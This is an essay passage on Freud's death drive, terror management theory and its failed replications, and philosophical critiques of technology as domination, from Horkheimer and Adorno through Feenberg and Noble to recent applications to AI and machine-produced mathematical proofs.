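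Freud looked for other people who repeat what hurts them. He watched a boy of eighteen months throw a wooden reel out of sight with a long "o-o-o-oh", meaning "gone", then pull it back by its string with a joyful "there". Freud connected the game with the mother's absences, and was puzzled that the boy acted out the departure far more often than the return. Some patients provoked their doctor into treating them as coldly as they felt their parents had. Other people, who showed no sign of neurosis, found that every friendship ended in betrayal. Freud could think of ordinary explanations for much of this, for example that the boy was taking control of something that had merely happened to him. But he thought these explanations didn't account for everything, and he attributed the rest to a compulsion to repeat.

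His explanation of the nightmares doesn't involve a wish to die. The disaster had overwhelmed these men because it caught them unprepared, and the dream takes them back so that they can develop the apprehension they had lacked and get the shock under control. As The Site's *Consciousness repetition and the death drive 1895 and 1920* points out, Freud is more than halfway through the book before he mentions a death drive. He gets there in four steps:

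1. The compulsion to repeat looks like an instinct, and it may reveal what every instinct is, namely an urge to restore an earlier state.
2. Living matter came from lifeless matter, so lifelessness is the earliest state it could return to.
3. Everything that lives dies from causes within itself.
4. Therefore "The goal of all life is death".

Freud, who proposed a drive toward death, had to explain why animals try to stay alive. He suggested that an organism fends off accidents because it wants to die only in its own way. He made an exception for the sexual instincts, which join cells together and prolong life, and ended with two opposed groups, the life instincts and the death instincts.

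The first step is the weakest, because repeating an event differs from returning to an earlier state. The soldier's dream takes him back to the disaster, not to the calm before it or to a lifeless state. The dream also fills him with terror, a violent form of tension, whereas a pull toward lifelessness should make him seek less tension. Freud's own account of the nightmares as attempts at control explains them better than the theory he went on to build.

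Freud linked the death instinct to aggression through sadism. He could not see how an instinct that preserves life could produce a wish to injure someone, so he supposed that sadism is a death instinct that self-love has pushed outward onto other people. He conceded that this idea made a "frankly mystical impression", and wrote that he did not know how far he believed his own theory.

### The prosthetic god

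Ten years later, Freud had lost these doubts. He wrote in *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930) that the theory had gained such a hold on him that he could no longer think in any other way, although he admitted that it still rested mainly on theoretical grounds. He described aggression as the greatest obstacle to civilisation. He thought a common interest in working together could not hold a society together because "instinctual passions are stronger than reasonable interests". If he was right, the schooling Condorcet proposed would not cure cruelty.

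Freud thought that society controls aggression by making each person turn it on himself as conscience, which watches over him "like a garrison in a conquered city". This leaves people with a constant sense of guilt. He also believed that any restriction on outward aggression increases self-destruction, so on his theory even a successful peace does some harm.

Freud describes tools as artificial organs. Spectacles correct the eye, the camera and the gramophone extend memory, and engines work like enormous muscles. Wearing them all, man has become "a kind of prosthetic God", magnificent but not happy, because the organs have not grown onto him and still give him trouble. Freud still lists the fall in infant mortality among technology's benefits, and says people should not conclude from their unhappiness that technical progress is worthless.

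Most of the book supports the view that technology only supplies the drive with weapons. Freud ends by observing that control over nature has made it easy for people to go on "exterminating one another to the last man". He criticizes the communists on the same grounds, saying that abolishing private property removes one instrument of aggression but leaves the aggression unchanged, and he would presumably have said the same about abolishing bombs.

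Freud goes further in one sentence, where he writes that the destructive instinct, once tamed and directed at objects, must provide the ego "with the satisfaction of its vital needs and with control over nature". On this view, a man who fells a forest or blasts a tunnel is using a tamed form of the urge that would otherwise make him attack his neighbour. The drive would then supply some of the energy for building technology, as well as for using it. But Freud gives no example, and he says the tamed instinct has lost its original aim, so a plough need not express a wish to kill. He also traces tools to the old wish of a feeble and helpless animal to be all-powerful. He thinks destruction satisfies this wish too, which may be why the two motives are hard to separate.

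### Fromm and Segal

In *The Anatomy of Human Destructiveness* (1973), the psychoanalyst and social critic Erich Fromm rejected Freud's death instinct and divided aggression into two kinds. Benign aggression is a defence against threats, which humans share with other animals and which stops when the threat does. Malignant aggression serves no biological purpose, and Fromm found it only in humans. It includes cruelty and necrophilia, a term he used for a type of character and not just a sexual perversion. A necrophilous person is drawn to whatever is dead, decaying or purely mechanical, and wants to turn living things into lifeless ones. Fromm thought that people become like this when their circumstances prevent them from growing, so a better society would produce fewer of them.

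He saw the same attraction in the Italian Futurists, artists who praised speed, machines and war together before the First World War, and in men who treat their cars more tenderly than their wives. He added that driving a car or using a gadget is necrophilous only when it replaces an interest in life. This qualification is sensible, but it weakens his case about technology. An engineer who loves both engines and his children isn't necrophilous by this standard, so nobody can tell from an engine alone whether a love of dead things helped produce it.

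Fromm's main evidence was biographical. His longest case is Hitler, who in March 1945 ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and railways. The war was already lost and the German population would need these things to survive, so the order is hard to explain as the usual military practice of destroying what an army cannot hold. Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, reported that Hitler thought the nation had proved the weaker and did not deserve to survive. This looks like destruction for its own sake, and neither ignorance nor rivalry explains it well. The case shows that such a person can exist and come to command an industrial state, but not that he influenced how its technology was designed.

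Hanna Segal, a British psychoanalyst who helped found Psychoanalysts for the Prevention of Nuclear War in 1983, kept the death instinct but gave it a more modest basis. In *On the Clinical Usefulness of the Concept of Death Instinct* (1993), she explains it by how people respond to need rather than by the origin of life. A hungry baby can look for food, or can try to end the hunger by getting rid of the self that feels it and anything that arouses it. Segal thought everyone has both tendencies, and that the second does most of its harm when people direct it at others.

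In *Silence Is the Real Crime* (1987), Segal applied psychoanalytic ideas to the nuclear arms race. She argued that members of a group can hold beliefs about an enemy that would seem mad in one person, because they support one another's beliefs. They attribute their own destructiveness to the enemy, then fear the enemy and arm against it. Nuclear weapons make this worse, according to Segal. A soldier in an older war could hope that his children or his country would outlive him, but a nuclear war might leave nobody to remember him. The terror this arouses drives people back to the most primitive defences. They deny the danger or imagine themselves all-powerful, which strengthens the state of mind that led people to build the weapons.

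Much of this resembles the fear between armed neighbours that Herz described, except that Segal thinks part of the fear comes from inside. The end of the Cold War offers a rough test. If fear of a real rival kept the arsenals large, they should have shrunk when the rivalry eased, and they did, from about 70,000 warheads worldwide in 1986 to roughly 12,000 in the 2020s. Segal argued after 1991 that the Western powers had gone looking for a new enemy, and no nuclear power followed South Africa in giving up all the weapons it had built. But the large reduction is hard to explain if the rivalry was mainly a projection.

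### Repetition past the point of benefit

The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan and his followers return to the repetition that Freud discussed before his argument reached death. Lacan wrote in 1964 that "every drive is virtually a death drive", meaning roughly that drives keep circling their object and never finish. In *The Parallax View* (2006), the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek likens the death drive to the condition of the undead in horror films, who cannot stop, and treats it as the opposite of dying. Todd McGowan, an American film theorist, argues in *Enjoying What We Don't Have* (2013) that people get satisfaction from repeating a loss and will undermine their own good to do so. He concludes that a politics which promises to deliver the good is based on a misunderstanding of what people enjoy.

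This version has the advantage of describing something others can observe. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years among slot-machine gamblers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). One woman told Schüll that her aim was to keep playing and stay in what gamblers call the "machine zone", where nothing else matters, rather than to win. Some gamblers even found a win irritating because it interrupted them. They kept playing past the point at which the game could do them any good, and often knew it.

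Gambling machines were built to encourage repetition, but the gambler is the one who repeats, and profit explains the design without a death drive. Designers adjusted the speed, the seats and the size of the wins because people who sit longer spend more, and casinos chose the design that earned more. A manufacturer can therefore build a compulsion into a product without sharing it, which a search for destructive people among the designers would miss.

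### Becker and the fear of death

In *The Denial of Death* (1973), the American anthropologist Ernest Becker argued, against Freud, that people are terrified of death rather than drawn to it. Humans are animals that know they will die, and they could hardly get through the day if they kept this in mind. So they attach themselves to something that will outlast their bodies, such as a religion, a nation, a fortune or a great work, and try to be heroes by its standards.

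Becker's *Escape from Evil* (1975) explains how this leads to violence. Power attracts people because it makes them feel less mortal. Foreigners with other beliefs are a threat even if they are unarmed, because their beliefs suggest that one's own path to immortality may be only a story. People therefore humiliate, convert or kill them, and feel that they are fighting evil. If Becker is right, most of the harm comes from people who want to do good and to matter. A weapon or a giant dam might appeal to them because it makes them feel more powerful than death, even if they don't enjoy destruction.

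In the 1980s the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed Becker's idea into a testable theory, terror management theory. If beliefs about one's culture protect people from the fear of death, a reminder of death should make them defend those beliefs more strongly. Treger, Benau and Timko's *Not so terrifying after all?* describes the standard experiment. Some participants write about their own death and the others about something neutral, such as watching television. After an unrelated task that creates a delay, everyone reads an essay for or against their country and rates it and its writer. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favor the patriotic side more strongly.

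Early experiments found that reminding people of their own death had large effects on their judgments. In *Evidence for Terror Management Theory* (1989), Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 municipal judges in Arizona to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. The judges who had first written about their own death set it at $455 on average, and the others at $50. *Mortality Salience, Martyrdom, and Military Might* (2006), by Pyszczynski and colleagues, reported that a reminder of death made conservative American students more willing to support extreme military force, including nuclear weapons, and made Iranian students more favourable to suicide attacks. In *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (2010), Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher pooled 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between the reminder and the response. That is a gap between the groups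 of about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for social psychology.

### The replications

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), the largest test of the essay experiment, was designed to find out whether replications succeed more often when the original researchers help. The organisers needed an effect they expected to find, so they chose a 1994 study by Greenberg and colleagues. Twenty-one laboratories in the United States tested more than 2,200 people. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure the organisers had worked out with several of the original authors and other experts. The rest designed their own version from the published article, without expert advice.

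Neither group of laboratories found the effect. In the team's final analysis, published in 2022, people who had written about death differed from the rest by 0.07 of a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). The true effect may therefore be zero, and even the top of that range is far below the 2010 average. The organisers called this the worst possible outcome for their question, because without an effect they could not test whether expert help improves it.

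Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected that the team had not followed its own plan. They read the plan as requiring at least 40 people in each condition, or 80 in each laboratory, and some laboratories had fewer. When they left those laboratories out, they found a significant effect. The data collection also ran from September 2016 to May 2017, and one of the original authors had said beforehand that he would not run the study then because of the presidential election. Perhaps Americans were too preoccupied or too divided for the usual patriotic essay to work as it had in 1994.

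Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, addressed the first objection by repeating the analysis under every reasonable set of choices. They varied the minimum size of a laboratory and whether to count only laboratories that had expert advice. They included either everyone, only white participants born in the United States, or only those among them who identified strongly with the country, since the original researchers expected the effect mainly in such people. These and two other choices gave 72 combinations, 45 of them distinct, with samples of 224 to 2,225 people. Their Bayesian method could distinguish evidence against an effect from a lack of evidence, and most of the analyses gave evidence against it. Chatard and his colleagues had a fair point about the plan, but a result that appears only under some ways of selecting the data is weak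 support for a theory of war. The objection about the election is harder to dismiss, because no reanalysis can change when the laboratories collected the data.

Other replication attempts weaken the evidence that reminders of death change people's attitudes. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports one experiment with 101 people in Norway and another with 784 Americans online. Neither reproduced the effect on patriotism. Treger and colleagues also report a set of failed replications.

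The blog Replication Index also reports that hardly any published experiments on the theory found an effect below zero. Suppose a typical experiment had 20 people in each group. Chance would then push only about one result in a hundred below zero if the true effect were as large as the 2010 average, but about four in ten if it were as small as Many Labs 4 found. So either the true effect was much larger in the older experiments, or researchers left many disappointing results unpublished. The large replications make the second explanation more likely.

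Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people in 22 laboratories in 11 countries and confirmed one part of the theory, that a reminder of death brings death-related thoughts to mind. But the thoughts were stronger when there was no delay after the reminder. Greenberg and his colleagues had argued that people first suppress such thoughts, which then return after a distraction. The standard experiment includes a distraction for that reason.

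A follower of Becker can reasonably reply that writing about death for a few minutes is very different from dreading it for a lifetime, and that failed experiments with students cannot refute an account of pyramids and crusades. By the same reasoning, the successful experiments could not have confirmed it. Without them, Becker's explanation of power is about as well supported as it was in 1973, when it was a persuasive but untested interpretation of history.

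### Could anything refute the death drive?

No large replication project like Many Labs has tested Freud's theory, and it is hard to say what one would measure. Freud himself looked for a refutation. In 1920 he said he would be relieved if his argument were wrong, and he asked biologists whether living things must die from internal causes. The biologist August Weismann thought that single-celled organisms need not die this way, and that death appeared later as a useful adaptation in larger bodies. The American researcher Woodruff had bred one such organism through 3,029 generations, and its last descendant was as lively as the first. Other researchers saw their cultures age and die, as did Woodruff when he left his in their own waste instead of giving them fresh fluid.

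Freud took the deaths to mean that he could continue his argument. He added that even if these organisms proved immortal, Weismann's view would hold only for the outward signs of death, because the forces pushing toward it might be at work unseen. He had now given up the test he had asked for, since deaths would support the theory but survival would not count against it. In 1930 he wrote that the death instinct works silently and escapes detection unless it is mixed with Eros, his name for the life instincts. The theory can then explain a cruel act as the death instinct turned outward, a guilty conscience as the same instinct turned inward, and a kind act as the life instincts winning. Popper complained that psychoanalysis in general could explain any behavior in this way.

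Evolution gives a stronger reason to doubt that such a drive exists. An animal with an inherited urge to die early would leave fewer descendants than its neighbours, so the urge would tend to disappear. Animals do age, but the biologist Peter Medawar explained in *An Unsolved Problem of Biology* (1952) how this could happen without any drive. Most wild animals die of accidents, hunger or disease before they are old, so natural selection has little opportunity to remove defects that appear only in old age. Freud cited fish that swim back to distant spawning grounds as evidence that instinct seeks an earlier state. Pacific salmon are perhaps the best example for his case, since they make this journey and then die, but they die because they put everything they have into breeding.

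Aggression toward others is different because it can gain an animal food, mates or safety. Evolution could well have produced a readiness to attack, and how strong it is in humans has to be judged from the evidence on violence. But if natural selection favoured aggression because it helped animals survive and breed, no death drive is needed to explain it. Such animals should also attack when they expect to gain, not merely to release built-up destructiveness. Freud wrote in 1920 that biology might one day overthrow "the whole artificial structure of hypotheses", and it has come close to doing so for his account of the death drive's origin.

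### What is left of the theory

The observations Freud began with still hold. People relive disasters in their sleep, return to lovers who mistreat them, and gamble away money they need. If "death drive" is only a name for this behaviour, it is a useful reminder that people may fully understand a harm and still not stop, a point missing from the simpler forms of the error view. But the name doesn't explain the behaviour, and it may lead people to think that nothing can be done about it.

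Nightmares that follow trauma can often be treated. In *Imagery Rehearsal Therapy for Chronic Nightmares* (2001), Barry Krakow and colleagues studied 168 women who had survived sexual assault and had frequent nightmares. About half learned to change a nightmare in any way they liked while awake and to rehearse the new version. Their nightmares decreased much more than those of the women still waiting for treatment. This fits Freud's first idea, that the dreamer is trying to master a shock, and does not depend on his later idea of a death drive.

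Compulsive behaviour also gives less support to fears about extinction than the word "death" implies. The gambler at the machine ruins herself, and perhaps her family, but she has no wish to harm anyone. To explain a war in the same way, someone would have to show that governments or companies also repeat their actions compulsively, rather than because each step benefits them or because a rival might get ahead. The remedy for the gambler is fairly plain, whatever explains her compulsion. Since 2021, for example, British rules have required each spin of an online slot game to last at least two and a half seconds.

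## Does modern technology carry a will to dominate?

The designers of the Las Vegas slot machines worked out how to make people sit longer, but it was nobody's job to ask whether people should. Philosophers call this instrumental reason, which means reasoning about the best means to an end without asking whether the end is good. Everyone does it sometimes, for example when mending a tap. But several twentieth-century thinkers argued that it has crowded out other kinds of reasoning in modern societies, and that it teaches people to treat nature, and then one another, as material to control. They blame a way of thinking that developed over time, so their argument doesn't depend on a destructive instinct like the one Freud proposed. If they are right, people who aren't cruel can build technology that dominates.

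### From fear to control

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, two German philosophers who had fled the Nazis, asked in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947) why humanity was sinking into a new barbarism when it had the knowledge to do better. They used "enlightenment" to mean the advance of thought in general, which they traced back to before Homer, and not only the ideas of the eighteenth century.

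Horkheimer and Adorno's account begins with early people's fear of a nature much stronger than they were. These people gave names to what frightened them, treated it as a spirit or a god, and tried to influence it with magic and sacrifices. Science offers a better defence, but Horkheimer and Adorno think it comes from the same fear. People believe they are safe only "when there is no longer anything unknown", so whatever science has not yet explained still looks like a threat.

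Leaving nothing unknown requires calculation. Predicting a thing requires treating it as an example of a general rule and ignoring whatever makes it different. The deer that the Greeks sacrificed in place of a king's daughter was a substitute, but it was still a particular, holy animal, whereas a laboratory rabbit is a specimen that any other rabbit could replace. Horkheimer and Adorno say that a scientist knows things to the extent that he can make them, much as a dictator knows people to the extent that he can manipulate them.

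Control also harms the person who exercises it. To work, wait and save, he must suppress his own impulses, which are part of nature too. He survives, but he gives up much of what he wanted to survive for. Horkheimer and Adorno think people lose sight of their purposes this way, because someone who has learned to treat his own wishes as obstacles can no longer say what the control is for.

Finally, people use the same methods on one another. Someone who sees a forest as timber and himself as labour has little reason to see his neighbour differently. Horkheimer and Adorno add that ruling over people also shaped how thinkers relate to things. Landowners gave orders long before philosophers arranged the world under general concepts, and a thinker keeps the same distance from things as a master whose servants handle them for him. In an industrial society, individuals are treated as statistics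 and even see themselves as successes or failures.

The step about self-denial is the most convincing, since most people know someone who saved for retirement and then no longer knew how to enjoy it. The claim about fear is much weaker, because people also investigate things out of curiosity. Horkheimer and Adorno present Bacon as the forerunner of the view that knowledge is power, and quote his scorn for learning that gives only satisfaction. But Bacon also wrote in *Novum Organum* that contemplating things as they are is worth more than all the fruits of invention. Dominating nature also doesn't automatically lead to dominating other people. A surgeon may treat a body as a mechanism for two hours and then comfort the patient. Horkheimer and Adorno try to explain why some people stop making this switch by looking at who gives the orders.

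### Odysseus and the Sirens

They illustrate all of this with a scene from Homer's *Odyssey*. Odysseus has to sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, tells them to row as hard as they can, and has them tie him to the mast so that he can listen. When he hears the song, he signals to them to let him go, but they leave him tied up and row on.

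The danger is real, and Odysseus deals with it by calculation. According to Horkheimer and Adorno, he finds a loophole instead of fighting the Sirens or taking another route. The ancient rule that anyone who hears the song is lost left open whether the listener had to be free to move. His solution requires self-denial, since he can hear the song only while he is unable to act on it. They compare him to someone sitting still at a concert. He also controls his men, who save his life and their own but know only that the song is dangerous, not that it is beautiful. They are like factory workers who must look straight ahead. The master loses something too, because he can no longer row or steer and depends on men who cannot hear him. *Odysseus and Enlightenment*, an article on their use of Homer, calls the interpretation "mournful".

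The poem can illustrate the theory but can't confirm it, and it also supports other readings. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), used the same scene as a model of good sense. A person who knows he will be weak later can restrict his own choices now, as a smoker does when he throws away his cigarettes. On this reading, Odysseus gives up nothing he would want on reflection.

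Elster seems right about the rope, but his reading doesn't explain why only one man on the ship gets to hear the song. Wax would have protected Odysseus as well, or the crew could have drawn lots for the mast. The Sirens made wax or rope necessary, but rank determined who got which. Horkheimer and Adorno would probably agree, since they place the fault in "a social context which induces blindness" and not in technology as such. They even see some hope in machines, because tools meant to control everyone must be ones that everyone can learn to use.

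### The river as a power supply

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger located the source of domination in the way things appear to people under modern technology, not in people themselves. *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) argues that modern technology is first of all this way of appearing, and only secondly a collection of tools. For hundreds of years a wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine and left the river as it was, but a hydroelectric plant makes the river a supplier of water pressure to drive turbines, which produce current for a network to send wherever someone orders it. Heidegger calls anything that appears in this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock that people keep ready for use. He grants that the Rhine may still be a river in a landscape, but only as something for the holiday industry to send tour groups to look at.

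People can also become stock, as the phrase "human resources" suggests. Heidegger describes a forester who walks the same path as his grandfather. The demand for paper now determines his work, whether he knows it or not. The paper goes to newspapers that supply the public with ready-made opinions.

Heidegger calls this way of seeing "enframing" and denies that it is a human drive. A drive would belong to people, who would use technology to satisfy it, whereas Heidegger thinks that things appear to people in a certain light before anyone decides anything. He says that Plato was responding to a reality that appeared as timeless Ideas, and did not cause it to appear that way. Engineers likewise respond to a world that already looks to them like a store of energy. So modern technology is "no merely human doing", and there is also "no demonry of technology". Heidegger worries most that people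 may forget that things could appear in another way, which he considers a greater danger than deadly machines. In *The Turning*, Heidegger (1962) concludes that people will never master technology by their own efforts alone, since the wish to master it is the attitude he is criticising. He places his hope in reflection and perhaps in art.

Heidegger has a point, since a planner who sees a river only as a source of electricity won't regret what the dam destroys. But modern technology differs less from older technology than he claims. His example of older technology is the windmill, which uses the wind as it comes and stores no energy. Medieval watermills did store energy, in ponds and behind dams. Mill owners in Toulouse dammed the Garonne in the twelfth century, and people bought and sold shares in the mills, so the river was already being treated as a store of energy and a financial asset.

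Leaving human decisions out of the story is also a moral problem. Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi Party in 1933, gave an earlier version of the essay as a lecture in 1949, in which he said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. The published essay keeps the remark about agriculture and drops the comparison, but the comparison follows rather easily from the theory. If what matters is that everything appears as stock, a combine harvester and an extermination camp are examples of the same thing, and the decision by particular people to murder others becomes a detail.

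### Machines made of people

The American historian Lewis Mumford attributed the will to dominate to rulers. In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967–70), he argued that the first great machine consisted of the labourers, overseers and scribes who built the Egyptian pyramids for a king they regarded as a god. He called this kind of organisation a megamachine. *Death and Apocalypse in the Digital Megamachine* (Samman, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) explains that, for Mumford, the megamachine has always strengthened the ruling class. The paper connects it to rulers' wish to live for ever, and interprets Jeff Bezos's rockets as an expression of the same wish.

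Drawing on an article by Gregory Swer, Samman and colleagues also say that Mumford borrowed the death drive from Freud but made it a product of the megamachine. He thought that people who live as parts of a machine feel deadened, and that some want to destroy themselves while others take out their misery on their neighbours. Like Fromm, Mumford thought a better society could produce fewer such people, and he contrasted authoritarian technology with a democratic kind that serves life.

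Samman and colleagues extend the idea to digital life. They discuss an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a bereaved woman orders an artificial copy of her dead partner, based on his messages and posts. The copy is so eager to please that she can't bear it, and it ends up in the attic. In their view, the wish to abolish death leads to something like this copy, which is neither alive nor dead. The story illustrates their idea well, but it is fiction and so isn't evidence for it. Vaccines also come from a wish to put off death, and they have mostly helped people live longer.

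Mumford's own example does not entirely support his view. The gangs who built the pyramids painted their names on the blocks, and one called itself the "Friends of Khufu", after the king. This sounds more like a proud team than a set of deadened parts. But men can be proud of work they were never free to refuse, and if these men had no way to contest the king's orders, he still dominated them.

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, thought that the machine no longer needed a king. In *The Technological Society* (1954) he used the word "technique" for all the methods that people have worked out by reason and made as efficient as possible, whether in metalwork, advertising or policing. Once someone shows that one method gets more done for less, the decision is practically made, and anyone who prefers another has to explain himself. Techniques also create problems that call for more techniques.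 Cars caused traffic jams, for example, which led to traffic lights and ring roads, which made room for more cars. Countless small improvements by people who never meet add up to a process that nobody directs. (The popes have since made a similar complaint about what they call the technocratic paradigm.)

Ellul's account doesn't depend on a will to dominate, whether from an instinct or from a king. Much of it also fits the incentive view, since a factory that turns down a cheaper method may lose customers to a competitor that adopts it. But a method's efficiency depends on which benefits and costs are counted. A power station that burns cheap coal is much less efficient if somebody has to pay for the smoke than if nobody does. People decide what to count and can change those decisions, so the search for efficiency depends more on human choices than Ellul suggests.

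### More than anyone can imagine

Günther Anders, who had studied under Heidegger, was more concerned with the atomic bomb than with power stations. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) he argued that people can now make much more than they can imagine, a difference he called the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave fire to mankind. A person can mourn one death, perhaps ten, but not the hundred thousand that the crew of one aeroplane can cause in a morning. An official who signs an order may know the expected number of deaths and still feel very little, because he can't picture them. He doesn't have to hate anyone to sign it.

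Psychologists have since found some evidence of this. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that students placed more value on providing clean water to save 4,500 refugees if the refugees' camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000. The experiment supports Anders on the limits of feeling, but it does not suggest that technology, which made those limits dangerous, also created them. People were presumably no better at imagining large numbers before 1945.

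Anders wanted people to train their imaginations. In his version of the story of Noah, nobody listens to Noah's warnings until he puts on mourning clothes for the people who will drown tomorrow. That evening his neighbours come to help him build the ark, so that his prophecy will turn out false. Ware (2022) discusses this approach in *Beginning Again at the End*. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy also adopted it, under the name "enlightened doomsaying". A vivid story might well move people more than a probability does, but it could also lead them to guard against the wrong catastrophe, since it can frighten them whether or not it is likely to come true.

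In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) compares the work of existential risk researchers, who prefer to use probabilities, with that of Anders, Heidegger and the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. He argues that the researchers' approach turns the future of humanity into "a technological optimisation problem". Every future is then judged by what technology could make possible. This fairly describes the researchers who worry about lost potential. It applies much less to the simpler aim of keeping people alive, which people had long before they had machines.

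### Is control itself the fault?

Marcuse, who had worked with Horkheimer and Adorno, drew a more radical conclusion than they did. In the 1960s he argued that workers taking over the factories would not be enough, because an interest in domination shapes machines from the start. He thought a free society would need a different science and technology, based on treating nature as a partner instead of raw material.

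The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas answered Marcuse in *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968). Human beings must get their food and shelter from nature, which requires them to predict and control it. Even a bridge-builder who loves the river as a friend has to calculate the load. Tools take over the work of the body, first that of the hands and legs, then that of the senses and the brain. Habermas thought that as long as people have such bodies and must work to live, they will want this kind of control, and that there is no other technology to replace the one they have.

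Habermas thinks the fault lies in letting technical control displace public argument. People have to control nature, but they also have to agree on how to live together, and they can do this only by giving one another reasons. Engineers can calculate how high a dam must be to supply a city with water, but not whether the city may flood a village to get it. Politicians who call the second question technical and say only experts can decide it avoid arguing with the villagers. Habermas therefore wants to restore public argument, which doesn't require changing the engineering.

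In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), Habermas argued that Horkheimer and Adorno's total critique of reason undermines itself. If all reasoning is a hidden exercise of power, then so is their reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and nobody has grounds to believe it.

This is a good objection to Horkheimer and Adorno's sentence "Enlightenment is totalitarian", but their view was not that simple. In their preface, they assume without proof that a free society needs enlightened thinking. They also write that the concepts people use to dominate one another make it possible to measure injustice. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) stresses this dialectical side of the book, its way of finding opposite tendencies in the same thing. However, Horkheimer and Adorno said their criticism would prepare the way for a positive concept of enlightenment, which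 they never worked out. Without it, a reader can't tell which reasoning to trust. Habermas at least offers a test, which is whether the people affected can answer back.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Andrew Feenberg, an American philosopher who studied with Marcuse, thinks Habermas conceded too much by leaving design to the engineers. In *Questioning Technology* (1999) he argues that more than one design will usually work, and that social interests help decide which one people build. Engineers then write the choice into their standards, and eventually it looks like simply good engineering. For example, exploding boilers killed thousands of people on American steamboats in the first half of the nineteenth century, while the owners resisted paying for safer ones. Congress passed effective rules in 1852, and today hardly anyone would describe a safe boiler as a compromise between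 safety and efficiency.

Users can also change what a technology is for. In the early 1980s, the French telephone administration gave away Minitel terminals so that people could look up telephone numbers and other information. Many used the system to chat with strangers instead, and Feenberg takes this as evidence that planners do not have final control over how a technology is used.

Marcuse's claim still needs a case in which builders chose the more controlling of two equally good designs. The historian David Noble comes close to providing one in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, engineers found two ways to automate the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. In record-playback, the machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements on tape as he made the first part by hand, then repeated them. In numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the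 movements from a drawing and put them on the tape, and the machinist mainly loaded it and kept watch. General Electric developed record-playback in the late 1940s. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed numerical control with US Air Force money and demonstrated it in 1952. Numerical control became the standard, and record-playback almost disappeared.

Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control largely because it took decisions away from machinists at a time when strikes were frequent. One General Electric engineer told him that it put management in control of the process, and asked why management shouldn't have that control. But the Air Force also had a technical reason to prefer numerical control to record-playback, which repeated a machinist's recorded movements. It wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, which no machinist could cut by hand accurately enough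 to make a useful recording. Noble's case is stronger for the simpler parts that most workshops made, where record-playback was cheaper and easier to learn. Even there, managers may have wanted control because it made output more predictable, and not for its own sake.

Heidegger's theory doesn't distinguish between the two designs, since both record a skill on tape and keep it ready for use. This is a useful warning that even with the design that seems more liberating, a firm could record its best machinist and then dismiss him. Ellul would have expected the more efficient method to be adopted, but which was more efficient depended on whether managers counted a machinist's judgement as an asset or a risk. Habermas can explain why people wanted to automate the work, but not why the tape had to be made in the office.

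Feenberg's approach explains the most. From the 1970s, small computers attached to the machines made it practical for machinists to write and correct programs on the shop floor. Some firms let them do so, and others kept the programming in the office. So the original design did reflect a wish for control, as Marcuse claimed, but it was the wish of particular managers and officers, and later engineers could build machines that let firms choose who programmed them without needing a new science.

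### What the applications to AI add

Some recent writers apply these theories to AI, with varying results. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) points out that people make demands on technology itself, for example by having AI write descriptions of houses for sale. They even take holidays to "recharge" so that they can be more productive afterwards. These are good examples of what Heidegger meant, but they don't add to his argument.

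Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, compares nuclear weapons with gene editing and AI. The nuclear powers found a fairly simple way to avoid extinction, which was not to use their weapons, though this still depends on their goodwill or self-interest. There is no similar agreement about gene editing or AI. Someone could use gene editing to spread infertility through a mosquito population, and the change might spread much further than intended. Thomson recommends stepping back, at least briefly, from the demand to act at once, because anxiety about these technologies may reveal something about how people now see the world. The comparison is more useful than this advice, and it owes little to Heidegger. A bomb differs from a spreading gene in who can release it and whether anyone can stop it afterwards. These differences matter a great deal to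 a government, but an account in which the real danger is that everything appears as stock leaves them out.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, by the mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026), does more to develop the older theory. Horkheimer and Adorno had written that thought was becoming an automatic process, imitating machines so closely that a machine could finally replace it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. About ten thousand software agents had produced it in 88 hours. It was 166 pages long and came with 616,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. When Gamburd wrote, nobody had publicly claimed to have read it all. He argues that for three centuries someone had understood practically every proof that mathematicians accepted, and that they can now accept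 proofs nobody understands.

This makes an old and rather vague complaint easier to check. Horkheimer and Adorno did not explain how anyone would notice that reason had become a mere tool. In mathematics, we can ask whether anyone can explain why a theorem is true. Using computers does not rule out such an explanation. In August 2026, two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, made progress on related equations with the help of machines, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas to another mathematician, Terence Tao, in a half-hour phone call.

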